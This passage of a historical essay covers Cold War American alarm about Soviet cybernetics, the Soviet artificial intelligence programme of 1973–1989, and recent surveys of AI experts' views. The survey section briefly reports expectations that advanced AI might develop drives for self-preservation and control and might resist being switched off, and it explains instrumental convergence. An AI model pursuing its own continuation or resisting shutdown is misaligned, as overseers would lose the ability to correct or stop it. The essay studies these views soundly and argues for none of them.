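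These cautions disappeared when the Air Force took up the subject. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, head of its foreign technology division, wrote in the Air University Review (1967) that the 350 centres would form part of the physical structure for automating Soviet society. He relied heavily on Ford and introduced him as a professor at American University, so readers could easily have mistaken a restatement of Ford's opinion for independent support. As further evidence he quoted a sentence about the growing use of cybernetics to control the Soviet economy from the Odessa conference, where the American visitors had found mostly plans.

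Sleeper knew of a more modest interpretation. Levien and Maron (1964), in *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union*, surveyed the subject for officials and the military at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. Sleeper quoted their view that the Soviets wanted better technology, a more rational economy and machines for intellectual work, but he thought the real aim was probably much larger. He believed the Communists could use cybernetics to decide when to seize power in other countries, and he offered a formula:

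P = S / O

P is the potential for a takeover, S the power of the local Communist Party and O the situation in the country. He admitted that it would take experience to find the proper values of P, but he gave no units for S or O and no way to measure them. The formula therefore amounts only to the claim that a Communist Party is more dangerous when it is strong and its opponents are weak.

He also contrasted America's many incompatible computers and programming languages, an "electronic Tower of Babel", with the planned networks of the Soviet Union. Soviet ministries were in fact building hundreds of separate systems that could not exchange data. He ends the article by warning that Americans might one day have such a network imposed on them from a "control center in Moscow".

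### Promises in print, refusals in secret

Gerovitch attributes the error to CIA analysts mistaking the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. This was easy to do because the CIA's assessment of Soviet research on artificial intelligence (CIA 1964) relied chiefly on openly published Soviet literature. Men like Berg and Glushkov wrote much of the literature on cybernetics, and they had good reason to present their plans as settled state policy because they needed money and official support. The analysts took the Party Programme of 1961 as confirmation that the state had decided to make cybernetics an instrument of national policy, but the Programme did not provide any computers or oblige any ministry to share its figures.

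Generals and ministry officials who opposed projects stopped them in closed reviews without having to publish their objections, so Americans could read the promises without learning of the refusals. A reader in Washington who saw Kitov's article in the 1961 collection, for example, would naturally have taken him for an official spokesman, and probably had no way of knowing that the Party had expelled him.

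The analysts also misread the debate about thinking machines. The CIA's 1964 report described a June 1962 conference in Moscow where about 1,000 specialists discussed the question. The physiologist Anokhin argued that machines could only solve problems that people set, using methods that people supplied. Glushkov replied that some machines already set and solved smaller problems of their own while working on a larger one. He thought a machine could become cleverer than one person, or even a group, but never cleverer than human society as a whole.

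The analysts thought the unusual freedom of this debate showed how important the research was to the regime, but this is weak evidence, because the Soviet government kept its most valued computer projects, such as missile defence, secret. Philosophers and mathematicians could dispute the nature of thought in public partly because doing so revealed nothing of military use. The analysts also thought Kolmogorov's side seemed to be winning, though Berg, who ran the official programme, wrote in the same year that machines would never think.

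They were much better at judging published science, because they could check its reasoning on paper but could not learn from reading whether Soviet ministries would obey Glushkov. They rated Soviet theoretical work on artificial intelligence as about equal to American work. Two years later they called a method of pattern recognition by Mark Aizerman and his colleagues probably the most important Soviet mathematical contribution to machine learning. In this method, each example the machine has seen exerts an influence that weakens with distance, rather like an electric charge, and the machine assigns a new case to the class whose examples influence it most. In 1992 researchers at Bell Laboratories used this idea in the support vector machine, which became one of the standard methods of machine learning.

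Manufacturing was also hard to judge from scientific papers. In 1964 the analysts thought Soviet engineers could probably build whatever equipment the theorists designed. CIA economists later reported that Soviet computers frequently broke down and often stood idle for months because nobody could program them. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) had the subtitle "Little Prospect for Catching Up".

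Ford and his colleagues were right that Soviet leaders would spend heavily on computer-based management systems. *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a contractor's study for the CIA, describes a massive Soviet programme, beginning in 1966, to introduce them. But the systems did not form the single network through which Ford and his colleagues expected Moscow to control the economy.

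Ford had a stake in the threat seeming large, since his task force existed to study it, but he seems to have been sincere. He kept making the case in public, and at a Georgetown University conference in November 1964 he predicted that new information techniques in government might become a field of international competition within fifteen years.

### Arrow, Simon and the Wiesner panel

Wiesner had headed the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and regarded Wiener as his mentor, so he was not hostile to cybernetics. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired his panel. Its members included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey, the computer scientist Willis Ware, and two mathematical economists, Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. The panel met several times in 1963, before Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended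 the study.

Gerovitch presents Arrow's doubts as part of the panel's assessment, but Arrow had already set them out on 1 November 1962, four weeks before Kennedy asked for a review, in a letter to Walter Heller, the President's chief economic adviser. He thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research that American corporations were already doing. Operations research uses mathematics to find the best way of organising work, such as deliveries or production schedules. This answered Ford's complaint that the United States had no national programme, because American companies could be doing the same work without one.

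Arrow's second reason was that the Soviets were collecting enormous amounts of economic data that nobody knew how to use well. He also doubted that computers would bring "perfect stability" even if Americans handed their political decisions to them. He thought better intelligence, by which he presumably meant information about the economy, would improve policy much more, while a computer might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". He was criticizing the basic idea as well as Soviet equipment, so his objection would still have applied if the Soviets had owned better machines.

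Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theory Machine Pushkin had criticized, also took part in the panel's work. Nearly thirty years later, in his 1991 autobiography, he recalled that the CIA had given Kennedy a thick report about a Soviet plot "to conquer the world with cybernetics". He wrote that if the panel had confirmed the danger, American research in artificial intelligence would have had all the money it could use for years, but the panel reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story".

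Simon's story makes the panel look good, and he told it after events had proved the sceptics right. The panel's work also ended early, so its verdict may have been less definite than he remembered. But he was correct about the members' incentives. Several worked in fields that would have gained from a national effort to catch up with Soviet cybernetics, and they had no obvious financial reason to play the threat down.

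The panel's knowledge of the subject better explains its judgment. Arrow and Hurwicz had both studied the mathematics of allocating resources, the problem Soviet planners wanted computers to solve. Ware was following Soviet computing closely. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963), a RAND volume he co-edited on the years 1959 to 1962, appeared while the panel was meeting. American specialists had also visited Soviet laboratories. Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum went to Moscow in the summer of 1960 for a congress on automatic control, visited research institutions and reported on Soviet artificial intelligence, machine translation and new computers. Ford's analysts could read the same Soviet publications, but the panel's members had a much better idea of how hard the promised results would be to achieve.

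Wiesner was not a neutral organiser. In February 1963, while the panel was still working, he wrote to Schlesinger about the Soviet "cybernetics binge". A memoir by Spurgeon Keeny records that Wiesner considered the idea of a "cybernetics gap" "ridiculous in the extreme". A panel that Ford had chosen might have reached a different conclusion. Yet Wiesner also supported George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré he disagreed with, who had sent him a manuscript predicting that the West would soon worry about a "computer-gap" as it had about a missile gap. Wiesner sponsored his further research and the publication of a revised version.

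In 1964, Wiesner visited the Soviet Union to see the results of the Soviet cybernetics "binge". According to Keeny, the only modern automated factory he could find was a plant that bottled champagne. The story is weak evidence, since Soviet officials would probably not have shown a former White House adviser their military factories. By 1965 Soviet engineers were also preparing computer control systems for steelworks, though the CIA's analysts knew of these mainly from Soviet descriptions.

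### Money for the machines, suspicion of the word

Gerovitch argues that the scare had two opposite effects on American research. It drew science officials' attention to how people and computers work together, but it also made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect. The evidence for both effects is mostly indirect.

From 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) generously funded artificial intelligence and Project MAC, a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marvin Minsky, who worked on artificial intelligence there, recalled that "it was heaven" and that there was no way to spend so much money. The panel's honesty therefore did little harm to Simon's field.

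The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office that paid for this work, had ties to cybernetics. He had attended Wiener's weekly discussions after the war and had worked closely with Miller and Rosenblith. Wiesner appointed him to head a separate panel on scientific and technical communications, so he divided his time between the Pentagon and Wiesner's office. He wanted people to work directly with a computer and get immediate answers, instead of handing in a batch of work and waiting for results. In 1963 he urged the research groups he funded to make their systems compatible so that they could exchange data, an idea that later led to ARPANET.

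These connections show that Licklider knew the people studying the Soviet threat, but they do not show that the threat got him his budget. He had published his plan for close cooperation between people and computers, "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in 1960, before the CIA's first warning. He later recalled persuading Pentagon officials by telling them that military command was essentially a problem of interaction between people and computers, an argument that did not depend on Soviet cybernetics. The scare may have made officials more willing to listen, but Licklider would probably have made the same proposals without it.

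The evidence that the scare damaged the reputation of the word "cybernetics" comes partly from the recollections of Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cyberneticist. He said that officials wanted to "chase out cybernetics", then added that they had neglected it rather than suppressed it. Other causes came before the scare. Wiener's refusal to do military research after Hiroshima had brought him under FBI surveillance long before Ford's briefing. Americans had also begun to use the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, as the CIA's analysts noted in 1964. Some of the people most alarmed by Soviet cybernetics wanted more of it in the United States. Sleeper complained in 1967 that the American effort could not compete with the Soviet one.

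## The Soviet artificial intelligence programme, 1973–1989

Americans had used the name "artificial intelligence" since the mid-1950s, but no body in the Soviet Academy of Sciences had it in its title until 1973. Germogen Pospelov, who did most to introduce the name, did not take it literally. In a 1986 report he told the Academy that, strictly speaking, artificial intelligence "does not exist and will not exist". He also described how far the country had fallen behind in information technology and asked the Academy to set up a council for artificial intelligence.

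### What Germogen Pospelov denied

Pospelov was a retired air force general who came to artificial intelligence through aircraft controls. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov* records that his first dissertation, in 1949, was on how to stop unwanted oscillations in rudder controls, a fault like the one that makes Wiener's gun turret swing past its mark. His second was on blind landing systems. Nobody supposes that such systems think, so an engineer with this background could easily value what a machine does without believing that it has a mind. He called the name "artificial intelligence" a metaphor.

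In a 1985 book written with two colleagues and quoted by Kirtchik, Pospelov defined artificial intelligence as the ability of computers to produce the same results that people produce by creative work. He argued that computers can do this only because people have put their knowledge into them, so a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between programmers. Berg and others had used the same argument in the 1960s to show that a computer is a tool.

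Pospelov did not contradict himself by denying that a computer has a mind while wanting money for what it could do. Kolmogorov, who defined thought by what a system can do, might have counted the same results as thinking. Although worded as a forecast, Pospelov's "will not exist" does not rule out any particular achievement, so no later program could prove it wrong.

He may also have made the denial for tactical reasons. The label was controversial, and academicians who disliked talk of thinking machines could more easily vote for a council whose founder disliked it too. But he had taken the same position a year earlier in a technical book for researchers, which suggests that he believed it. Dmitry Pospelov, a mathematician who shared his surname and was the field's intellectual leader, was more cautious. In 1976 he told *Literaturnaya gazeta* only that no existing program could imitate human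 intelligence, and that logic and calculation could not fully explain it.

### From a council to an association

The Academy recognised the field in stages, and Germogen Pospelov headed both of its first two bodies.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Scientific Council on Artificial Intelligence, inside the Academy's Committee on Systems Analysis |
| 1974 | Section on artificial intelligence in the Council on Cybernetics; first Soviet congress on the subject, in Tbilisi |
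| 1975 | Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Tbilisi |
| 1987 | Separate Council on Artificial Intelligence, grouped with computer engineering instead of cybernetics |
| 1989 | Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence, with Dmitry Pospelov as president |

The 1975 conference brought 220 foreign scientists to Georgia, more than a hundred of them American. Patrick Winston of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired its international committee, whose members included Minsky, John McCarthy of Stanford and the elderly Berg. The Soviet papers were more theoretical than the American ones, which a Soviet participant later described as narrow, utilitarian and lacking theoretical justification, "but effective".

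The committee's list of participants also included four Jewish scientists whom the Soviet authorities had refused permission to emigrate, according to *AI & State Security, Sept ’75 (37.10)* (1975), an item in the underground human-rights bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*. One was the well-known cyberneticist Aleksandr Lerner. Another, O. Ya. Gelman, had lost his post at the Georgian Institute of Cybernetics, which was helping to host the conference. As in Lavrent'ev's institute in 1949 and 1950, the state suspected particular people for reasons unrelated to their views on machines.

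Contacts between Soviet and Western researchers grew for a few years. In 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting American universities, IBM and Xerox, and Germogen Pospelov and the British scientist Donald Michie organised a meeting near Leningrad. The exchanges slowed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists able to lead a project in artificial intelligence. In 1986 Pospelov estimated that 250 people were working in the field, while the United States probably had several thousand. The 1975 figure counts only potential project leaders, so the two Soviet figures do not show how much the field grew. If each of 35 leaders had six colleagues in 1975, the field would already have had 245 people. In 1986 Soviet artificial intelligence still had no journal, research centre or university department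 of its own.

Politics helped Pospelov get his council. Afinogenov's *Andrei Ershov and the Soviet Information Age* connects the period with Gorbachev's warnings to the Party about competing with a capitalism of computers and robots. In 1987 the Academy's leaders made artificial intelligence a high priority. They recommended reopening closed computational linguistics departments in Moscow, Kiev, Novosibirsk and elsewhere, and starting a department of cognitive psychology at Moscow University.

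### Running a seaport

The main Soviet theory in the field was situational management, which Dmitry Pospelov had been developing since the mid-1960s. He wanted to use it to control systems too complex to describe with formulas, such as a city, an ecosystem, a multinational company or a seaport. Tarasov (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, calls Pospelov the father of artificial intelligence in the Soviet Union and Russia.

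Suppose twenty ships are waiting outside a port with ten berths. There are 20 × 19 × … × 11, or about 670 billion, ways to fill the berths, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would need almost eight days. The harder problem is stating what it costs to put each ship in each berth. If somebody can do that, mathematicians can find the cheapest arrangement without checking them all.

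Those costs are very hard to state in a real port, because they may depend on how ripe a cargo of fruit is, whether the wind will keep the tugs in harbour, and whether a crane crew will agree to work late. Pospelov expected such difficulties in general, because many large systems are unique, their purpose cannot be reduced to a quantity to maximise, and some of their parts are people with wills of their own.

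An experienced dispatcher copes anyway, using a fairly small number of orders, such as bringing a ship in, holding it outside or moving another one out of its way. In situational management, a system's builders start from these orders and work out which situations call for each. They first need a language in which the computer can describe the port as a set of relations, for example that the fruit ship is very close to the entrance and a grain ship is occupying the only berth with cold storage. The computer then assigns this description to a class of similar situations. Rules that the builders have drawn up with practitioners link each class to suitable orders. One rule might be to hold a ship with perishable cargo close by if its berth will soon be free, and otherwise to move the ship that is in the way. If several orders fit, the program can predict and compare their results.

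Pospelov called such descriptions semiotic models, because they use signs with meanings instead of only numbers or formal deductions. To handle words like "close", he developed what he called pseudo-physical logics, which put "very far", "quite far", "neither far nor close" and "very close" on a scale. A program can then reason roughly, as people do, and infer that if the tug is very close to the ship and the ship is very close to the berth, the tug cannot be very far from the berth. He developed these methods in dialogue with Lotfi Zadeh, an American born in Soviet Azerbaijan whose fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true.

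A system that takes its rules from good dispatchers can pass their skill on to weaker ones, but it also copies their mistakes. If nobody can state the port's purpose, it is also hard to show that the program runs the port better than the good dispatchers did. One could count spoiled cargoes and days of delay, but that would mean choosing a goal. Kirtchik finds some applications, or at least experiments, in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but concludes that the Soviet programme remained far more speculative than the American one.

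### The maze and the giromat

Pospelov developed his ideas partly in opposition to the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw in the late 1950s as a more general successor to their Logic Theory Machine. A user gives the program a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions. The program searches for a difference between the present state and the goal, then for an action that reduces it. If that action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal. In the port, the ship is outside and should be at a berth, so the difference is its location, and a tug can reduce that difference. If every tug is busy, the next goal is to free one.

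In *Thinking and Automata* (1972), Pospelov and the psychologist Pushkin called this the maze model of thought, in which the solver picks the most promising passage at each fork. They objected that real problems seldom come with the options already listed, and argued that discovering the options is often the hard part. A dispatcher might save the fruit by having it unloaded into barges, for example, although barges were not on the list.

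They named their alternative the giromat, a word from Stanisław Lem's science-fiction novel *The Magellanic Cloud*. A giromat would build a model of its surroundings in its memory and use that model to construct the maze that leads to the goal. Pospelov had written in 1969 that the only way to make machines more creative was to build inside them "a semiotic system" of the external world.

Some of their evidence came from Pushkin's films of chess players' eyes. Babintseva's *Rules of creative thinking* (2023) explains that Pushkin regarded chess as a model of how dispatchers direct aircraft, and concluded that the mind first widens its field of search and then considers many solutions together. Pushkin also objected that Newell and Simon had relied on students' spoken accounts of their reasoning. Simon applied for money to buy an eye-tracking camera, though it is unclear whether he ever ran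 the experiments. Both sides therefore seem to have agreed that eye movements would be useful evidence.

The objection identifies a real gap in the General Problem Solver, because somebody has to write its list of actions. The giromat did not fill this gap, however. A machine that builds its own maze must still choose among possible things to put in it, and then find a way through. Pushkin and Pospelov had added an important stage to the maze model, but had not shown that a machine could do without search. Pushkin thought Pospelov's methods were closer to human problem-solving than Newell and Simon's, but still could not fully capture how the mind works.

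American researchers had similar trouble. In his 1991 Moscow dissertation, Gerovitch describes a crisis in the 1960s, when researchers moved established approaches, including the search through a maze, from laboratory puzzles to real tasks. The approach that advanced in that decade treated thinking as a matter of knowledge. Pospelov's insistence on giving the machine a model of the world was therefore less distinctively Soviet than it seems when compared only with the General Problem Solver.

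### A champion that did not count

Members of the Academy's sections on artificial intelligence often classed chess programs as operations research, which excluded Kaissa from the field. Mikhail Donskoy's group wrote Kaissa at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. It won the first world computer chess championship in 1974, the year the Academy created its section on artificial intelligence. Kaissa worked by search. A search program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those, scores the resulting positions and chooses the move that leads to the best one it can force. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. Programmers therefore make the program skip any line once it provably cannot affect the choice.

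The sections excluded Kaissa because it did not imitate the way people think about chess. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, tried to write a program that did. He described a master's play as a control system with three levels and published an algorithm in 1968. With government support, he and a group of mathematicians worked on a program named "Pioneer". In 1979 he proposed using its methods to plan repairs at power stations, and later for 15-year and 25-year plans for the national economy. Pioneer never became a competitive player, and he gave it up only a few years before his death in 1995.

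The contrast between the two programs is the closest thing to an experiment on the Soviet definition of artificial intelligence. Soviet researchers built one chess program that searched and one that copied a master, and only the first succeeded. This does not refute situational management, because the rules of chess supply every option in advance. Pushkin's objection to the maze model is therefore weakest for chess and much stronger for running a port. But the definition excluded the most successful Soviet program in a classic test of machine intelligence, which made it a poor guide to what computers could do.

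It also conflicted with Germogen Pospelov's definition of artificial intelligence as producing the results of human creative work. Kaissa met that definition, and Pospelov had himself used chess programs to explain it. Some people were asking machines to work the way people think, even though they denied that machines could think.

### Learning from examples

The programme also left out statistical learning. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, also at the Institute of Control Sciences, did not belong to the Academy's bodies on artificial intelligence or attend the Soviet international congresses on it in the 1970s. Neither did Mark Aizerman's group there, whose method of pattern recognition had impressed the CIA.

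Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when a rule that fits known examples will also work on new ones. Their answer depends on how flexible the available rules are. Suppose a machine must separate two kinds of points on a sheet of paper by drawing a straight line. Three points that are not in a row can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can separate the two kinds each time. Any set of four points has at least one labelling that no line can separate. The capacity of straight lines on a plane, now known as their VC dimension after the two men, is therefore 3. If h is this number and n is the number of examples, the gap between a rule's error on the examples and its error on new cases shrinks roughly in proportion to √(h/n), so four times as many examples halve the gap. If the rules are flexible enough to fit any labelling, a perfect score on the examples does not guarantee accuracy on new cases.

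A machine that learns this way needs many examples and a way to measure its errors, but it doesn't need a dispatcher's explanations or a model of the world in words. The Soviet programme left out learning from examples, which later became the main method of artificial intelligence. Vapnik went on to help create the support vector machine at Bell Laboratories. The neural networks behind today's language models come from a different line of research, and the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis only partly explains their success.

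The omitted work was not banned, and the Council on Cybernetics had a separate section for it, under the names "adaptive systems" and "bionics". The CIA had drawn the boundary differently in its 1964 report on Soviet artificial intelligence, which covered pattern recognition, machine learning and brain modelling together with problem-solving machines.

### Doctrine, rivals and equipment

Marxist doctrine best explains the language of the programme. Pospelov's denial that artificial intelligence exists repeats what Soviet philosophers had taught for decades. The belief that human thought is special gave researchers a reason to copy how people reason, and the belief that thought is social may also have encouraged work on language and culture. Dmitry Pospelov cited Lotman's circle of semioticians and used the folklorist Vladimir Propp's analysis of fairy tales to look for ways to describe typical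 characters and courses of action.

Doctrine explains the exclusions less well. Using a statistical method does not imply that a machine has a mind, so it should have troubled a Marxist less than a giromat with a model of the world in its memory. By 1964, the CIA analysts had concluded that dialectical materialist dogma was not inhibiting Soviet research in the field. American researchers in the 1970s also mostly favoured symbols and rules over learning from examples, so excluding statistics was not peculiar to Marxists.

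Rivalry is a better explanation. The new field had to distinguish itself from operations research, systems analysis, economic cybernetics and ordinary programming, which already had institutions and money. Kirtchik stresses this need. Kaissa, Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and Aizerman's group all belonged to one strong institute that could claim credit for their work. The evidence is circumstantial, because a sincere belief about the nature of intelligence would have produced the same boundary.

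Poor funding and equipment explain the programme's small size and slow progress. After seeing American laboratories in the 1970s, leading Soviet specialists judged their own theory comparable, and in some areas better, but thought they were behind in money, training, machines and applications. They had an interest in claiming this, but the CIA also concluded that Soviet computers were behind. The shortage of computers may also have encouraged researchers to write theory instead of programs. It cannot explain why the Academy's sections disowned Kaissa, which had used the available computers so well.

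Situational management also suited what the state wanted from computers. In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov piloted a project named "Granite", which was meant to join the separate management systems in Soviet industry into one network, as Glushkov's OGAS would have done. Unlike the earlier plans, Granite was also meant to let managers work with descriptions in words. Americans would have called such a program an expert system, so the Soviet style was closer to American practice than its philosophy suggests.

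### Choice or control

Gerovitch gave a cultural explanation of the Soviet style in a 2011 essay, "Artificial Intelligence with a National Face". In the summary on his page *History of cybernetics*, he writes that American and Soviet specialists both looked for universal mechanisms of thought, but generalised from how people made decisions in their own societies. Americans, who thought of freedom as choice, modelled thinking as choosing among options. Soviet citizens had little choice in politics or in the shops, and Russian culture prized creativity over choice, so Pushkin and Pospelov imagined a mind that creates its own options.

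Kirtchik replies that such explanations can mislead. In Soviet writing, she argues, creativity was contrasted with mechanical activity and had little to do with freedom of choice. She gives more weight to Marxist philosophy, both official and unorthodox, and to control engineering, the profession from which much of the field came. Control engineers work on keeping systems on course, so they naturally treat intelligence as a means of running ports and factories, while an economist like Simon might start from a person making a decision.

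The engineering half of her explanation has the best support because it fits these people's work before artificial intelligence. Germogen Pospelov had worked on aircraft controls, and Pushkin had studied railway dispatchers. The Marxist half is harder to test because Kolman and Kolmogorov had drawn opposite conclusions from the same philosophy. Gerovitch's explanation is harder still to test. Dispatchers make choices all day, even in a country where consumers have few, and the Americans who turned from search to knowledge in the 1960s had not lost their freedom of choice. His theory could still help explain why the maze seemed natural to Newell and Simon.

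In the conference paper *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, Kirtchik (2025) again describes a Soviet emphasis on control instead of individual choice, and presents situational management as an example of the "cultural and political" character of Soviet projects. She and Gerovitch therefore agree that Soviet society shaped the science, and disagree mainly about which part of society did so. She also calls the programme's picture of Soviet society "potentially subversive", because it showed society as a system that organises itself through local contacts.

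The idea came partly from Mikhail Tsetlin, who had worked with Bernstein and studied simple devices that learn from reward and penalty. If a device has two possible actions, each reward commits it one step further to its present action and each penalty takes it one step back. When it runs out of steps, it switches to the other action. Tsetlin and his colleagues believed that many such devices could coordinate better by responding to their own results than by following a central plan. In a port, for example, tugs might learn which berths to serve without waiting for the harbour master. In 1984 Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky explained these ideas to general readers in the book *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*.

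A reader could apply that title to the Soviet economy, but the censors apparently saw no threat in the book, since the Academy's own publishing house printed it. Kirtchik herself adds that the same researchers were giving managers new tools for controlling people, and that their programme took no direct part in attempts to reform the system. By the late 1980s, when the Academy finally gave artificial intelligence its own council, reformers wanted the market to coordinate the economy. A market also works through local dealings without a conductor, but it did not depend on Pospelov's models.

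## Worldview and employer in expert judgments of AI today

Historians have to infer what Soviet specialists thought about machine intelligence from articles, letters and a few transcripts. Today's AI experts answer surveys and put dates and probabilities on their predictions, so researchers can check whether their opinions vary with their jobs and whether their forecasts come true. But the people who see the most advanced systems up close usually work for the companies that sell them, so their confidence may come from what they have seen or from what they stand to gain.

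### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

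The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that someone can always switch off a badly behaved AI. Berg and other Soviet writers who insisted that computers are only tools would have fitted in this group. People in the second cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The two outlooks overlap, since 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

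The average ratings differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

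Working in industry seems to make little difference here. Industry respondents agreed only 0.3 points more than academics that the risks are overstated, while individual answers typically varied by about 1.2 points. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, because Field's percentages fit a total of 86 people who gave an occupation, which would mean 14 people from industry and only eight safety researchers. Industry respondents also disagreed most with the claim that safety work wastes time.

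The safety researchers differ much more from everyone else, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Self-interest could explain their views too, because their careers depend on the risk being worth studying. But people who already think the risk is large also have a good reason to become safety researchers, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

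Field favours a third explanation, that sceptics do not know the arguments. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, which could explain part of the difference. The relationship is also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated, so knowledge accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

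Field tested whether arguments change opinions by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three contained warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts very rapid progress. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Opinions barely changed. Field takes this as evidence that worldviews are stable, but only 87 people got beyond this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether arguments can change someone's worldview.

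### What sceptics and believers expect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a "normal" technology, a category that includes ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and they expect the last step to take decades. A model may pass a medical examination long before hospitals can rely on it, because hospitals have to change their procedures and answer for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a separate species and expect people and organisations to stay in control.

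The linguist Emily Bender doubts that language models understand anything. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on strings of words cannot learn what the words mean, because meaning connects words to speakers' purposes and to the world. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders in small talk. Then the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

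Bender and Koller's main claim is about understanding rather than performance, so no test score can refute it. Their octopus story does imply a prediction about performance, though, and language models now give sensible advice in many situations that are new to them. A defender can reply that newer models also train on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers, so they no longer learn from text alone.

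Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that the products work but distrusts the promises. "A.I. isn't vaporware. But the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is," he writes. Vaporware is the industry's word for a product that a company advertises but never delivers. He complains that since about 2022 people have used one name for spam filters, the most advanced models and machines that do not exist yet, which he thinks helps the industry. He is right that the success of a spam filter is not evidence about superintelligence, but the success of the most advanced models may be, and his argument about names does not show how strong that evidence is.

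Others expect enormous change soon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and could begin "perhaps in the coming decade". In the same statement, the company conceded that almost everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

The AI Futures researchers, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, are more specific. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes one of their milestones, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that three of the researchers moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, and that two of the three, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier in 2026. So a person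 can hold a strong worldview and still revise a forecast in either direction.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The largest measured difference between company insiders and outsiders comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives further figures from the study.

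| | US adults | Responding staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work (people with jobs) | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to take over by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
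| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth rates come from putting each person's answers into an economic model. An economy growing at 5.4 per cent a year doubles in about 13 years, and one growing at 17.1 per cent doubles in less than four and a half. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), notes that beliefs about time savings contribute most to this difference. Some economists doubt that growth will be so fast. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites an essay by Ben Moll and a co-author that questions the most dramatic of Anthropic's earlier scenarios.

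The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a very similar degree. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experiences of AI, not in their theories of the labour market.

The researchers were studying how their own company's staff judge its product, and employees who chose to answer may be more enthusiastic than those who did not. But if staff were just advertising, they would probably also exaggerate what AI does today. Many of them also predicted that AI could do most of their own job within four years, which is bad news for anyone who lives on a salary but better news for an employee who owns shares. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion by November 2026.

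### Separating what people gain from what they see

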